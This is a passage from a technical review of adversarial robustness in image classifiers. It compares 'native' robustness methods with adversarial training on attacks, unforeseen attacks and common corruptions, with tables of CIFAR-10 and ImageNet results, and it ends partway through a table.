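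Suppose an attack has fooled the first of three predictors, and they score "dog" and "car" as (2, 12), (5, 1) and (6, 3). The averages are 4.3 for dog and 5.3 for car, so the attack would succeed if we simply averaged the scores. CrossMax turns the scores into (−10, 0), (0, −4) and (0, −3). The medians are 0 for dog and −3 for car, so the answer is still dog.

The same step hides information from a gradient attack. In this example, the final lead of dog over car depends only on the third predictor, so the gradient through the other two is zero. Until the ranking changes, the attacker can't use the gradient to learn how to fool the second predictor. Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) had already found in *MORA* that leading attacks could not reliably evaluate defences that combine several models.

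Fort and Lakshminarayanan had another argument for their network's robustness. When they altered an image to raise the network's score for a class, the changes looked to people like that class rather than noise. They hypothesised that models with this property would generally be robust.

*Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, November 2024) reported an adaptive attack that reduced the network's accuracy almost to zero. But Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that the attack had exceeded the perturbation budget. It ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round could change the previous round's image by a further 8/255. The total change reached about 30.5/255 by the fourth round and could reach 160/255 by the twentieth. Zhang and Tramèr acknowledged the mistake in December.

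In their corrected paper, published in February 2025, they keep the attack within 8/255, average gradients over the network's noise, and use 100 test images from each dataset. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Original claim, AutoAttack | Re-test, AutoAttack | Re-test, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | about 72 | 61.8 | 10.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | about 48 | 47.9 | 13.6 |

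With 100 images, the sampling error in the last column is about three points, far too small to explain these drops. According to Fort, the first re-test used a simple demonstration version of the model. He attacked a stronger version within the proper budget and measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. Depending on the exact figure, that is either less than half of the original claim or slightly more than half.

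Fort also argues that some of the successful attacks should not count as failures. He showed an audience two attacked pictures, a house that the network now classified as a road and a sea that it classified as a mountain, along with a short list of possible classes. Most people agreed with the network's labels. Two pictures are too few to establish how often this happens. Fort's argument would also apply to every network tested at 8/255, so it does not restore the claimed match with adversarial training.

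### Later tests of image purification

Purification defences also avoid adversarial training, instead cleaning each image before passing it to an ordinary classifier. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested adaptive attacks on methods that clean images by compressing and reconstructing them. One compression model, Hyperprior, did well against attacks that used its true gradients but failed against black-box attacks and attacks that used substitute gradients, a clear case of gradient masking.

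Another model, CRDR, produces more realistic reconstructions, and it lost little accuracy under the adaptive attacks. Attacks using its true gradients were the most effective or close to it, as one would expect if those gradients were informative. At 16/255, however, substitute gradients sometimes worked better, which suggests some masking at large budgets.

*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites work by Kassis and colleagues on purification with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. That work traces the failures of this defence to incorrectly computed gradients. Wrong gradients weaken an attack and make a defence look more robust than it is. By contrast, the first attack on the multi-resolution network broke its budget, which made that defence look less robust.

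### How well have researchers tested native methods?

The table orders the main methods by the strength of their tests against attacks. All budgets are L∞ unless marked otherwise.

| Method | Strongest test | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz networks | Certificate | L2, mostly 36/255 to 108/255 |
| VOneNet | Adaptive PGD, by its designers | 1/255 |
| Input-gradient penalty (Swin) | AutoAttack and masking checks | Up to 4/255 |
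| Filter-frequency penalty | AutoAttack | 1/255 |
| Large-filter first layer | AutoAttack | 1/255 |
| FrequencyLowCut pooling | AutoAttack | 1/255 |
| ASAP pooling | FGSM and APGD | 1/255 on ImageNet, unstated on CIFAR-10 |
| Fixed DCT front end | PGD | Just under 1/255 |
| Early freezing, weight reversion | No attack | – |

Only a certificate rules out attacks that nobody has invented yet, and only within its norm and radius, provided the software computes the bound correctly. VOneNet's position is based on an attack adapted to its noise, but AutoAttack might still lower its score.

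A missing adaptive test matters more for some designs than for others. The filter penalty of Lukasik and colleagues leaves an ordinary network of convolutions and ReLUs, with no randomness for an attack to average over and no new steps for it to smooth. A better attack could lower the network's robust accuracy below its AutoAttack score, but is unlikely to erase the 18-point gain over a network trained without the penalty. The gradient penalty deserves more suspicion, so the extra checks that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran for gradient masking are important.

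Simple attacks overstate robustness more than strong ones do. On ResNet-20, switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered the penalised network's score by 15 points and the ordinary network's by 20. The fixed DCT front end's 67% under PGD could fall by a similar amount.

### What a score at 1/255 can show

Most of the native results on CIFAR-10 use a budget of 1/255, while the usual test allows 8/255. The larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does, so robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows. The penalised ResNet-20 scores 29% under AutoAttack at the smaller budget, so it cannot exceed 29% at the standard one and may well score close to zero.

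The linear approximation shows roughly how fast accuracy can fall. In the earlier example, one brightness step lowered the probability of the correct class from 0.9 to 0.49. If the loss kept rising at the same rate, eight steps would lower the probability to less than 0.01.

A score at 1/255 can show whether a method makes a network more stable than an ordinary one trained the same way. A low score is especially informative because one brightness step is the smallest change an 8-bit image can store, and a network that fails there fails at every larger budget. But a high score can't be compared with the CIFAR-10 figures on RobustBench, and a test at a single budget can't show whether accuracy falls to zero as the attack grows, which is one of the simplest checks for masking. Testing the same network at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 brightness steps would allow both the comparison and the check.

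## How does native robustness compare with adversarial training?

Adversarial training still gives the highest accuracy under the attacks it trains against. With the same network and budget, it beats the best native methods by two to nine percentage points. Like adversarial training, those methods require choosing a norm in advance and lower clean accuracy. Native methods might do better against unanticipated attacks, but the main benchmark for such attacks has not included native methods.

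### Scores at the same budget

As of April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench classifies 93.68% of clean test images correctly and 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255. It is a WideResNet-94-16 with about 365 million weights, adversarially trained with an extra 300 million synthetic images. The second-place entry adds an operation called MeanSparse to the same network. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack that replaces the operation's gradient with a smoother one lowers this to 73.10%.

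*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019, later revised and greatly enlarged) reports ImageNet accuracy under PGD at 4/255 of 58.0% for an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-Base and 57.1% for a vision transformer. Their clean accuracies are 76.1% and 76.8%. AutoAttack would probably lower the robust scores somewhat.

Few native methods have scores at these budgets. The table lists the experiments that compared a native method with adversarial training on the same network under the same attack. All figures are accuracy in per cent, and accuracy under attack is measured with AutoAttack.

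| Network and dataset | Native method | Budget | Native, clean | Native, attacked | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Gradient penalty | L∞, 8/255 | 77.74 | 39.60 | 69.81 | 42.05 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz limit | L2, 0.5 | 76.93 | 53.04 | 86.99 | 61.88 |
| ResNet-50 with SiLU, ImageNet | Gradient penalty | L∞, 4/255 | 61.84 | 30.58 | 60.58 | 33.40 |
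| Swin-B, ImageNet | Gradient penalty | L∞, 4/255 | 77.78 | 51.58 | 77.20 | 56.12 |

The gradient penalty's 39.60% on CIFAR-10 is 34 points below the top of the leaderboard. But adversarial training of the same PreAct-ResNet-18 reached 42.05%, so most of the gap comes from the top model's size, extra data and training recipe. A fair comparison would require training a WideResNet-94-16 with the gradient penalty on the same synthetic images the top model used.

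The filter penalty, smoother downsampling and VOneNet have no comparable scores, because their main attack results use a budget of 1/255 or less. In one case, though, adversarial training can be ranked above the filter penalty. One-step adversarial training at 8/255 gave Lukasik and colleagues' ResNet-20 an accuracy of 36.09% under AutoAttack. A smaller budget can only raise that accuracy, so at 1/255 it must exceed the 29.14% that the filter penalty achieves with clean training.

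### Clean accuracy and computing cost

Stronger adversarial training lowers clean accuracy further. Kaufmann and colleagues list the clean accuracy of ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet against L∞ attacks of different sizes. It was 76.1% with ordinary training, 69.1% with training at 2/255, 63.9% at 4/255 and 54.5% at 8/255.

Native methods that protect about as well as adversarial training also lose clean accuracy, as the Swin-B results show. The filter penalty lowers clean accuracy less but also gives much less robustness.

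The two approaches differ more clearly in how much computation they need. According to *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026), adversarial training needs around nine times as many arithmetic operations as ordinary training, most of them to compute the attack. The filter penalty with weight decomposition adds almost no computation to ordinary training, while the gradient penalty makes training take about two and a half times as long.

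### Must accuracy and robustness conflict?

In 2019, Tsipras and colleagues argued that some loss of clean accuracy may be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, restate their model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each example has one strong feature and d weak ones:

$$x_0 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}, \qquad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\,1), \qquad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d} .$$

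Let p = 0.9, α = 2 and d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. Each weak feature then averages η = 0.036 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that uses the sign of their sum is still right 97.7% of the time. An L∞ attacker can shift every weak feature by 2η, or 0.072, which reverses their averages and cuts that classifier's accuracy to 2.3%. A classifier that uses only x₀ is right 90% of the time, with or without this attack.

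No classifier can combine the two advantages. After the attack, the weak features of a +1 example look exactly like those of a clean −1 example. Only x₀ still differs, equaling +1 in 90% of the attacked +1 examples and 10% of the clean −1 examples. A classifier that labels attacked +1 examples correctly must therefore mislabel the clean −1 examples that are identical to them. This limits its accuracy under attack to p/(1 − p) = 9 times its error rate on clean data, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 9% accuracy under attack.

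This limit applies to every training method, including native ones. It depends on the strong feature, x₀, being wrong for some examples that the weak features classify correctly. If x₀ always matched the label, one classifier could be perfect both with and without the attack. How much the limit matters for photographs depends on how much predictive information exists only in features that a small perturbation can reverse.

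Current networks probably have not reached such a limit. Stalder and colleagues cite an estimate that people would classify about 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, well above the leaderboard's 73.71%. They also report that adversarially training a WideResNet-28-10 for longer and with more synthetic images raised its clean accuracy from 88.96% to 90.12% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 61.60% to 64.40%. The two could not have risen together if a gain in one already required a loss in the other.

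In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the conflict to how adversarial training treats images near a decision boundary. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and picked out the correctly classified images that an attack of only 0.8/255 could make it misclassify. Weakening the training attacks on these images barely affected the network's robustness, and with a suitable setting it improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attacks on the other images made the network much less robust. Full-strength attacks on images near the boundary therefore seem to reduce accuracy while adding little robustness.

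Their method uses weaker attacks for those images and adds a consistency rule. It attacks two augmented versions of an image and blends the results. The network's prediction for the blend should match the same blend of its predictions for the unattacked versions. This is meant to make the network's internal features change gradually along the path to an adversarial example, as long as the final label stays the same. Wang and colleagues report a better balance of accuracy and robustness than 14 related methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Their experiments show that current training loses some accuracy needlessly. This does not contradict Tsipras and colleagues' theorem, which is about the best possible classifier.

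### When one kind of robustness excludes another

Tramèr and Boneh use the same model to ask whether a classifier can withstand several kinds of attack. They add an L1 attacker, who can change the input by a limited total amount but may apply all of it to one value. With an L1 budget of 2, this attacker can turn x₀ from +1 into −1. Spending the same budget on the weak features would shift their sum, which averages about 111, by only 2.

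The table gives accuracy in per cent for the numbers used above.

| Classifier | No attack | L∞ budget 0.072 | L1 budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Sum of weak features | 97.7 | 2.3 | 97.5 |

The same problem affects any other classifier. The L∞ attack on a +1 example leaves x₀ alone and makes the weak features look like those of class −1. The L1 attack on a −1 example reverses x₀ and leaves the weak features alone. Both attacks produce inputs with the same distribution, but the correct labels are opposite. Any classifier therefore has an average error of at least 50% over the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

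Small shifts and rotations of the image conflict with L∞ attacks in a similar way. An attacker who can move x₀ to many positions can hide it among the weak features, so a network must ignore x₀ to resist shifts and rotations but rely on it to resist L∞ attacks. The lower bound on the average error for this pair approaches 50% as the number of positions grows. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction already give 49 positions.

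Tramèr and Boneh caution that their model is much simpler than real data. In experiments, they trained networks on whichever attack raised the loss most for each image. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, these networks were usually 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate than networks trained against each attack alone. An MNIST network trained against L∞, L2 and L1 attacks did worse, with only 52% accuracy when they used attacks that need no gradients. Part of its apparent robustness came from gradient masking, even though they had trained it on strong multi-step attacks.

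Any native method that makes a network rely on some features and ignore others could run into the same conflict. The filter penalty's losses on low-contrast images may be a mild example.

### Attacks that nobody trained against

Defenders rarely know which attacks they will face, so Kaufmann and colleagues built a test around attacks that a defence may not train on. They wrote 19 attacks, 18 of them new, with a common form:

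$$x_{\text{adv}} = A(x,\delta), \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon .$$

The function A changes image x in a particular way, and δ holds its adjustable settings. For example, δ sets the intensity of each snowflake in the snow attack, and how strongly each block of the image is averaged in the pixelation attack. PGD searches for settings that fool the network. The benchmark averages a network's accuracy over eight of the attacks, which also include warping the image, overlaying wood grain and changing its JPEG coefficients.

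The table gives some of the ImageNet results in per cent.

| Network | Training | Clean | PGD, 4/255 | Unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50 | With CutMix | 78.6 | 0.5 | 6.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial, L∞ | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial, L2 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | Adversarial, L∞ | 76.1 | 58.0 | 22.3 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-Huge | No attacks | 86.3 | 0.0 | 17.7 |
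| DINOv2 ViT-Large | No attacks | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 |

Adversarial training helps against unseen attacks, and training against L2 attacks helps more than training against L∞ ones. But DINOv2, a large transformer pretrained on a huge collection of unlabelled images, has the highest score without any adversarial training. ConvNeXt-V2-Huge also scores higher than the adversarially trained ResNet-50s, although PGD attacks succeed against it on every image. Robustness to small L∞ changes therefore predicts robustness to other attacks poorly.

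These networks also differ in size and pretraining. An ordinary ConvNeXt about as large as the adversarially trained one scores 9.7%, compared with 22.3%. So for a given architecture, adversarial training remains a strong defence even against attacks not used in training, though here it lowers clean accuracy by nearly eight points.

The benefit of adversarial training depends on the attack. Under the JPEG attack, which makes many small changes to an image's frequencies, the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-Base has 39.0% accuracy and ConvNeXt-V2-Huge has 0%. Under the kaleidoscope attack, which covers the image with coloured polygons, ConvNeXt-Base has 2.5% accuracy and ConvNeXt-V2-Huge has 24.3%.

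*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced the original version of the benchmark. The benchmark used six attacks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and divided each network's accuracy under an attack by the best accuracy that adversarial training against that attack could achieve. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 13.2 out of 100. AugMix raised the score to 23.2 and slightly improved clean accuracy. The best network trained against L2 attacks scored 50.7, but its clean accuracy was 76.8%, about 18 points below the AugMix network's.

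The original experiments also show that adversarial training can fit one attack too closely. As Kang and colleagues increased the L∞ training budget from 4 to 32 brightness steps, the score against L∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but the average score against the unseen attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8.

The main comparisons in both versions omit filter penalties, smoother downsampling and input-gradient penalties. AugMix and CutMix are the closest substitutes, but they alter the training images well beyond flips and crops. Dapello and colleagues attacked VOneNet under three norms, a much narrower range than snow, warping and polygons. A Lipschitz certificate covers any kind of attack within its radius, but most of the benchmark's changes are probably far too large to fall within it. Native robustness could plausibly extend to unforeseen attacks, but this is largely untested.

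Combining the two approaches looks promising. On CIFAR-10, Kaufmann and colleagues tried PixMix, which mixes training images with other pictures. Against unseen attacks, PixMix alone scored 15.0%, adversarial training at 4/255 scored 37.3%, and the two together scored 45.1%. Adding PixMix also raised the clean accuracy of adversarial training from 89.3% to 91.4%.

### Two kinds of overfitting

Adversarial training can lead to robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising while accuracy on attacked test images falls. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) traces this to training images that are hard to learn, such as unusual members of a class or mislabeled images.

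An attack increases the error on hard images more than on easy ones. Suppose a classifier's score for the correct class is 0.5 on a hard image and 4 on an easy one, which the logistic function converts to probabilities of 0.62 and 0.98. Each image's influence on the weights depends on its remaining error, which is 0.38 for the hard image and 0.02 for the easy one. An attack that lowers both scores by 1 raises these errors to 0.62 and 0.05, so the hard image influences training even more than before.

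Lee and colleagues followed the 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 training images during adversarial training. When the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, the network began to classify attacked versions of them correctly, and robust accuracy on the test set fell rapidly. Accuracy on easy training images did not change. Ordinary training showed only a slight decline at the same point. The network was apparently memorising the hard images, and removing them from training made it more robust. Because the right number to remove is difficult to find, Lee and colleagues instead train with less certain labels for harder images.

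Gradient penalties can have a related problem, since small gradients on the training images do not guarantee small ones on new images.

Catastrophic overfitting, which ruined the FGSM-trained Swin-B, is a different problem because the network fails against stronger attacks even on its training images. More data would therefore not necessarily help. Suppose the loss along the attack's direction is 0.1 at the original image, 4 after three brightness steps and 0.2 after eight. FGSM jumps to the eighth step, where the loss is only 0.2, so training does not correct the high loss at the third. PGD stops along the way and finds the loss of 4.

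Avoiding this failure would save a lot of computation. An FGSM training step needs two forward-backward passes, one for the attack and one for the weight update, while ten-step PGD needs eleven.

### Native methods inside adversarial training

Native methods can help one-step training avoid this collapse. Lukasik and colleagues combined their filter penalty with FGSM training at 8/255. The penalty raised ResNet-9's accuracy under AutoAttack from 0% to 40.14%. ResNet-20 did not collapse without the penalty, and adding it raised accuracy only from 36.09% to 36.47%. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 improved from 22.33% to 24.32%.

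In these CIFAR-10 experiments, the penalty therefore helps mainly by keeping training stable. Adversarial training already pushes early layers towards low frequencies, so a penalty that does the same adds little when training succeeds. The penalty rescued one network from catastrophic overfitting, which is limited evidence that it prevents the problem in general.

FrequencyLowCut pooling also prevented catastrophic overfitting in Grabinski and colleagues' 2022 experiments, and they report that combining it with FGSM training significantly improved robustness. After clean training, the same pooling changed robustness to attacks only marginally. This may be because aliasing gives the network fine patterns that it can use to defeat a one-step attack without becoming stable, and the pooling removes them. ASAP removes the same frequencies, so it should protect one-step training for the same reason,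 but its small gains after clean training do not establish this.

Training with multi-step attacks is more stable, and the gains tend to be smaller. A gradient penalty on attacked images barely improved the adversarially trained Swin-B, although smooth activations helped Xie and colleagues' ResNet-50 much more.

### Noise and a bilateral filter

In June 2026, Stalder and colleagues claimed a new record on CIFAR-10 by adding two simple operations in front of an adversarially trained network. They add Gaussian noise to the image and then apply a bilateral filter many times, during both training and use. The filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. In its standard form, the weight of neighbour q for pixel p is proportional to

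$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|p-q\|^2}{2\sigma_s^2} - \frac{(I_p-I_q)^2}{2\sigma_r^2}\right),$$

where I is brightness and the two σ values set how quickly the weight falls with distance and with a difference in brightness. If σ_r is 0.1, a difference of 0.03 (about eight brightness steps) barely reduces the weight, and a difference of 0.5 reduces it almost to zero. The filter can therefore smooth away a small perturbation while leaving strong edges sharp.

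Stalder and colleagues argue that noise and filtering stop different attacks. Noise moves an attacked image in a random direction, which often takes it out of the misclassified region if that region is a thin filament. A filter moves the image back towards the original, so it works best if the misclassified region is far from the original. An attack that survives both needs a misclassified region that is thick and close to the original image.

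The first test of the idea used EfficientNet-B0 on CIFAR-10, without adversarial training. The table shows accuracy in per cent at a perturbation budget of about 8/255. The last column shows accuracy under an attack that averages gradients over the noise.

| Preprocessing | Clean | L∞ attack | Averaged L∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Filter | 69.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Noise | 68.5 | 25.5 | 12.0 |
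| Noise, then filter | 67.9 | 36.5 | 18.9 |

Combining the two operations gains more than the sum of their separate gains, but the result halves under the stronger attack. The ordinary network is also weak for its architecture, which reached 90.38% clean accuracy in Lukasik and colleagues' experiments. The network trains on noisy images, so its robustness is not native.

Stalder and colleagues combined the preprocessor with adversarial training for their record attempt. Their best network, a WideResNet-82-12, is about half the size of the RobustBench leader. The table gives accuracy in per cent at the standard budget.

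| Network | Clean | AutoAttack | Averaged AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 90.12 | 64.40 | – |
| With preprocessor | 90.52 | 73.08 | 70.9 |
| WideResNet-82-12 | 93.04 | 71.41 | – |
| With preprocessor | 90.12 | 74.32 | 73.00 |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.71 | – |

The new network's claimed record is a score of 74.32%, 0.6 points above the leader's 73.71%. When AutoAttack averages over the new network's noise, its score falls to 73.00% and the lead disappears. This comparison is fairer, because the leader has no random steps and averaging would not change its score. The new network's clean accuracy is also 3.6 points lower. It still comes close to the leader's robustness with about 35% of the training compute and a sixth of the extra data, based on RobustBench's count of 300 million synthetic images for the leader.

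Stalder and colleagues tested this largest network only with the two versions of AutoAttack. They attacked the smaller ones in four more ways:

- APGD under an L∞ limit;
- APGD under an L2 limit;
- PGD with gradients averaged over the noise;
- an adaptive attack, TABPDA, that creates adversarial examples from filtered images without the noise.

The preprocessor improved accuracy by at least 5.5 points under each attack at the most relevant budget. Its advantage grew at larger budgets under every attack except TABPDA, so the researchers suspect that the filter masks some gradients.

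The preprocessor also helps less as networks and training runs grow. Under the averaged attack, it adds 6.5 points to the WideResNet-28-10 but 1.6 to the WideResNet-82-12. However, the WideResNet-82-12 with the preprocessor trained on a third as many synthetic images as the one without it. Stalder and colleagues suggest that large adversarially trained networks may learn similar filtering by themselves.

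## Does robustness to attacks carry over to corruptions and natural changes?

Networks that resist attacks also tend to resist random noise, for geometric reasons that do not extend to fog, low contrast or photographs taken in bad weather. On those images, the measured effects range from clear gains to clear losses. The effect of adversarial training depends heavily on the perturbation budget, while the effect of data augmentation depends on how closely the training images resemble the test images.

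### From the worst direction to a random one

Suppose an image lies at distance r from a flat decision boundary. An attacker who knows where the boundary is moves straight towards it and needs a perturbation of length r. Random noise of length ℓ in d dimensions moves the image towards the boundary by only about ℓz/√d, where z is a random draw from the standard normal distribution. The noise crosses the boundary if

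$$\frac{\ell z}{\sqrt d} > r .$$

Since z is typically about 1 in size, noise usually has to be around √d times as long as an attack, which is a factor of 55 for a CIFAR-10 image.

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved this relation and extended it to an attacker who can combine only m random directions. That attacker needs a perturbation of length r√(d/m). With 1% of the directions, about 31 on CIFAR-10, the perturbation has to be only ten times as long as an unrestricted one.

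Their proof also covers very slightly curved boundaries. For random noise on CIFAR-10 images, it requires a ball touching the boundary from either side to have a radius more than 15,000 times r. The formula still closely matched the noise robustness of the networks they tested.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the relation in the other direction, to predict how close an adversarial example should be. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ has a length of about σ√d, so the condition above becomes z > r/σ. If the classifier is wrong on a share μ of noisy copies, then

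$$r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. In their example, a linear classifier misclassifies 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1. Its nearest error is then at a distance of 0.23, although the noise has a length of 5.54. Doubling the distance to 0.46 would cut the error rate in that noise to about two in a million, so a small gain against attacks can bring a large gain against noise.

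The distances PGD found in real networks were close to this prediction. A theorem shows that for every classifier, however curved its boundary, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error cannot exceed −σΦ⁻¹(μ). For that distance to reach 0.5, the usual L2 budget on CIFAR-10, a network's error rate at σ = 0.1 must be below about three in ten million. Training on noisy images does not come close to this. With noise at σ = 0.15, Ford and colleagues reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images.

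Testing in noise is also an easy way to check for gradient masking. Several ImageNet defences that had only made gradients uninformative, including JPEG compression and random resizing, did not improve accuracy in Gaussian noise. But a genuine defence can also fail this check. An adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small perturbations but did no better in noise, because its decision boundary is far from flat.

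### The budget decides whether adversarial training helps

Ford and colleagues tested the public, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues on all 15 common corruptions, only three of which are noise. Adversarial training raised average accuracy. Compared with training on noisy images, it worked better against blur but worse against noise. On the most severe contrast reduction, however, it cut accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%.

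Results on ImageNet have been less favourable. Lukasik and colleagues report that *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* found that adversarial training can increase the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C.

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, argued that earlier studies had used public robust models without adjusting the attack budget used in training. They trained a PreAct-ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at several budgets. Its average accuracy on corrupted images was about 74.5% with ordinary training, 82.7% with adversarial training at 1/255 and 73.8% at 8/255. A larger budget lowers clean accuracy, and eventually this reduces accuracy on corrupted images by more than the added stability raises it.

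Training against small L2 attacks did slightly better, with 83.4% accuracy on corrupted images. Its accuracy on clean images was 93.6%, compared with 95.1% for the ordinary network. The L2 budget was only 0.1, while the corruptions are about ten times as large or more, so the benefit extends far beyond the region that training covers. Accuracy still fell on fog and low contrast.

On ImageNet-100, which has larger images, the gain almost disappeared. Accuracy on corrupted images rose from 47.5% to 47.7% with L∞ attacks and to 48.4% with L2 attacks.

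Kireev and colleagues also tested an input-gradient penalty on CIFAR-10 and found that it had only a limited effect on robustness to corruptions, even after they tuned its strength. This is discouraging for native robustness, since the gradient penalty comes closest to matching adversarial training under attack. But they used a small convolutional network, and a Swin-B with smooth activations, which tolerates a much stronger penalty, might do better.

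### What adversarial training does to the filter penalty's gains

Lukasik and colleagues report a significant decrease in corruption accuracy after adversarial training, but their figures are mixed. The table gives mean accuracy on CIFAR-10-C in per cent. Adversarial training used FGSM at 8/255, and the penalised networks used signal decomposition.

| Network | Clean training | Adversarial training | Change |
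|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 67.96 | 66.99 | −0.97 |
| ResNet-20 with penalty | 74.14 | 66.73 | −7.41 |
| ResNet-9 | 73.38 | 74.06 | +0.68 |
| ResNet-9 with penalty | 77.72 | 75.40 | −2.32 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 68.09 | 57.35 | −10.74 |
| EfficientNet-B0 with penalty | 71.87 | 63.07 | −8.80 |

Adversarial training barely changed the two plain ResNets' accuracy on corruptions. The penalised ResNet-20 started six points higher than the plain version but ended at almost the same accuracy, so adversarial training erased the penalty's benefit in this network. With weight decomposition, accuracy fell by 8.56 points. EfficientNet-B0 lost about ten points with or without the penalty.

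The small gain for the plain ResNet-9 is not evidence that resisting attacks helps with corruptions, because that network had collapsed during one-step training and scored 0% under AutoAttack.

The plain ResNet-20 also became much steadier under corruption than its average suggests. Its clean accuracy fell from 91.29% to 73.73%, but its accuracy on corrupted images fell by only one point, so the gap between the two shrank from 23 points to 7. EfficientNet-B0 also became more stable, but its 27-point loss on clean images outweighed that gain. Kireev and colleagues found 8/255 too large for corruptions, so a smaller budget might have improved all these results.

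At their best settings, native training and adversarial training are much closer on corruptions than under attack. The filter penalty added 6.2 points to ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10-C, and adversarial training at 1/255 added 8.1 points to the PreAct-ResNet-18. The networks differ, so this is only a rough comparison.

In Lukasik and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a corruption error of 78.65, or 78.36 with the penalty. If these figures are plain averages, as the paper's other corruption errors appear to be, both networks do much worse than the ordinary ResNet-50 that Yang and colleagues tested, which misclassified about 61% of the corrupted images.

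### Training on altered images

Data augmentation improves accuracy on corruptions more than either approach, but the resulting robustness is not native in the strict sense. In Kireev and colleagues' experiments, AugMix, which mixes randomly altered versions of each training image, raised the PreAct-ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 74.6% to 86.6%, with almost no drop in accuracy on clean images. Adding a loss that penalises the network for making different predictions on different versions of the same image raised accuracy to 88.6%. On ImageNet-100, the same combination reached 59.3%, almost 12 points above ordinary training.

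Adversarial training can add to this. Kireev and colleagues used a single attack step to perturb the network's internal features as well as the image. Combined with AugMix, this method reached 89.6% on CIFAR-10 and 61.1% on ImageNet-100.

A network trained only on images with Gaussian noise can become too specialized to the noise level it was trained on. Nearly all noise vectors with the same σ have nearly the same length, so the network is not trained directly on shorter perturbations. One such network had its lowest loss at almost exactly the training noise level, and a higher loss on images with less noise. Kireev and colleagues avoided this by leaving half of each batch clean. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was then 85.0%, compared with 80.5% for the best network trained entirely on noisy images. Adversarial training did not have this problem, because its attacker searches over perturbations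 of every size up to the budget.

More recent methods vary the alterations further. PRIME, by Modas and colleagues, adds spatial transformations. *Robustmix* extends mixup to make networks classify by low-frequency content and, according to the paper, does not need a large set of transformations chosen in advance. With RandAugment and EfficientNet-B8, it reached a mean corruption error of 44.8 on ImageNet-C, 16 points below the baseline. It is unclear from this combined result how much of the improvement came from the frequency preference.

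Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, combined a million computer-generated images with style transfer. An encoder network turns a photograph and a painting into features, and each channel c of the photograph's features takes on the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the painting's channel s:

$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(c,s) = \sigma(s)\,\frac{c-\mu(c)}{\sigma(c)} + \mu(s).$$

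If a channel has the values 1 and 3, and the painting's channel has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, the new values are 6 and 14. The larger value is still in the same place, so the object keeps its layout while its texture changes. A decoder then turns the features back into a picture.

Stylising made the generated images far less realistic by a standard measure, but it improved training. Siedel and colleagues suggest that arbitrary textures hide the unrealistic textures in generated images and make the network learn shapes instead. With longer training and some further augmentation, their network reached 93.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 97.01% on clean images.

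### When the test resembles the training

In 2021, Mintun and colleagues reported that augmentation helps most with corruptions that resemble it. They created CIFAR-10-C̄ and ImageNet-C̄ with corruptions chosen to differ from those in the standard sets. Siedel and colleagues tested a wide residual network on both the standard corruptions and these new ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent, from the best of three runs.

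| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C̄ | TinyImageNet-C | TinyImageNet-C̄ |
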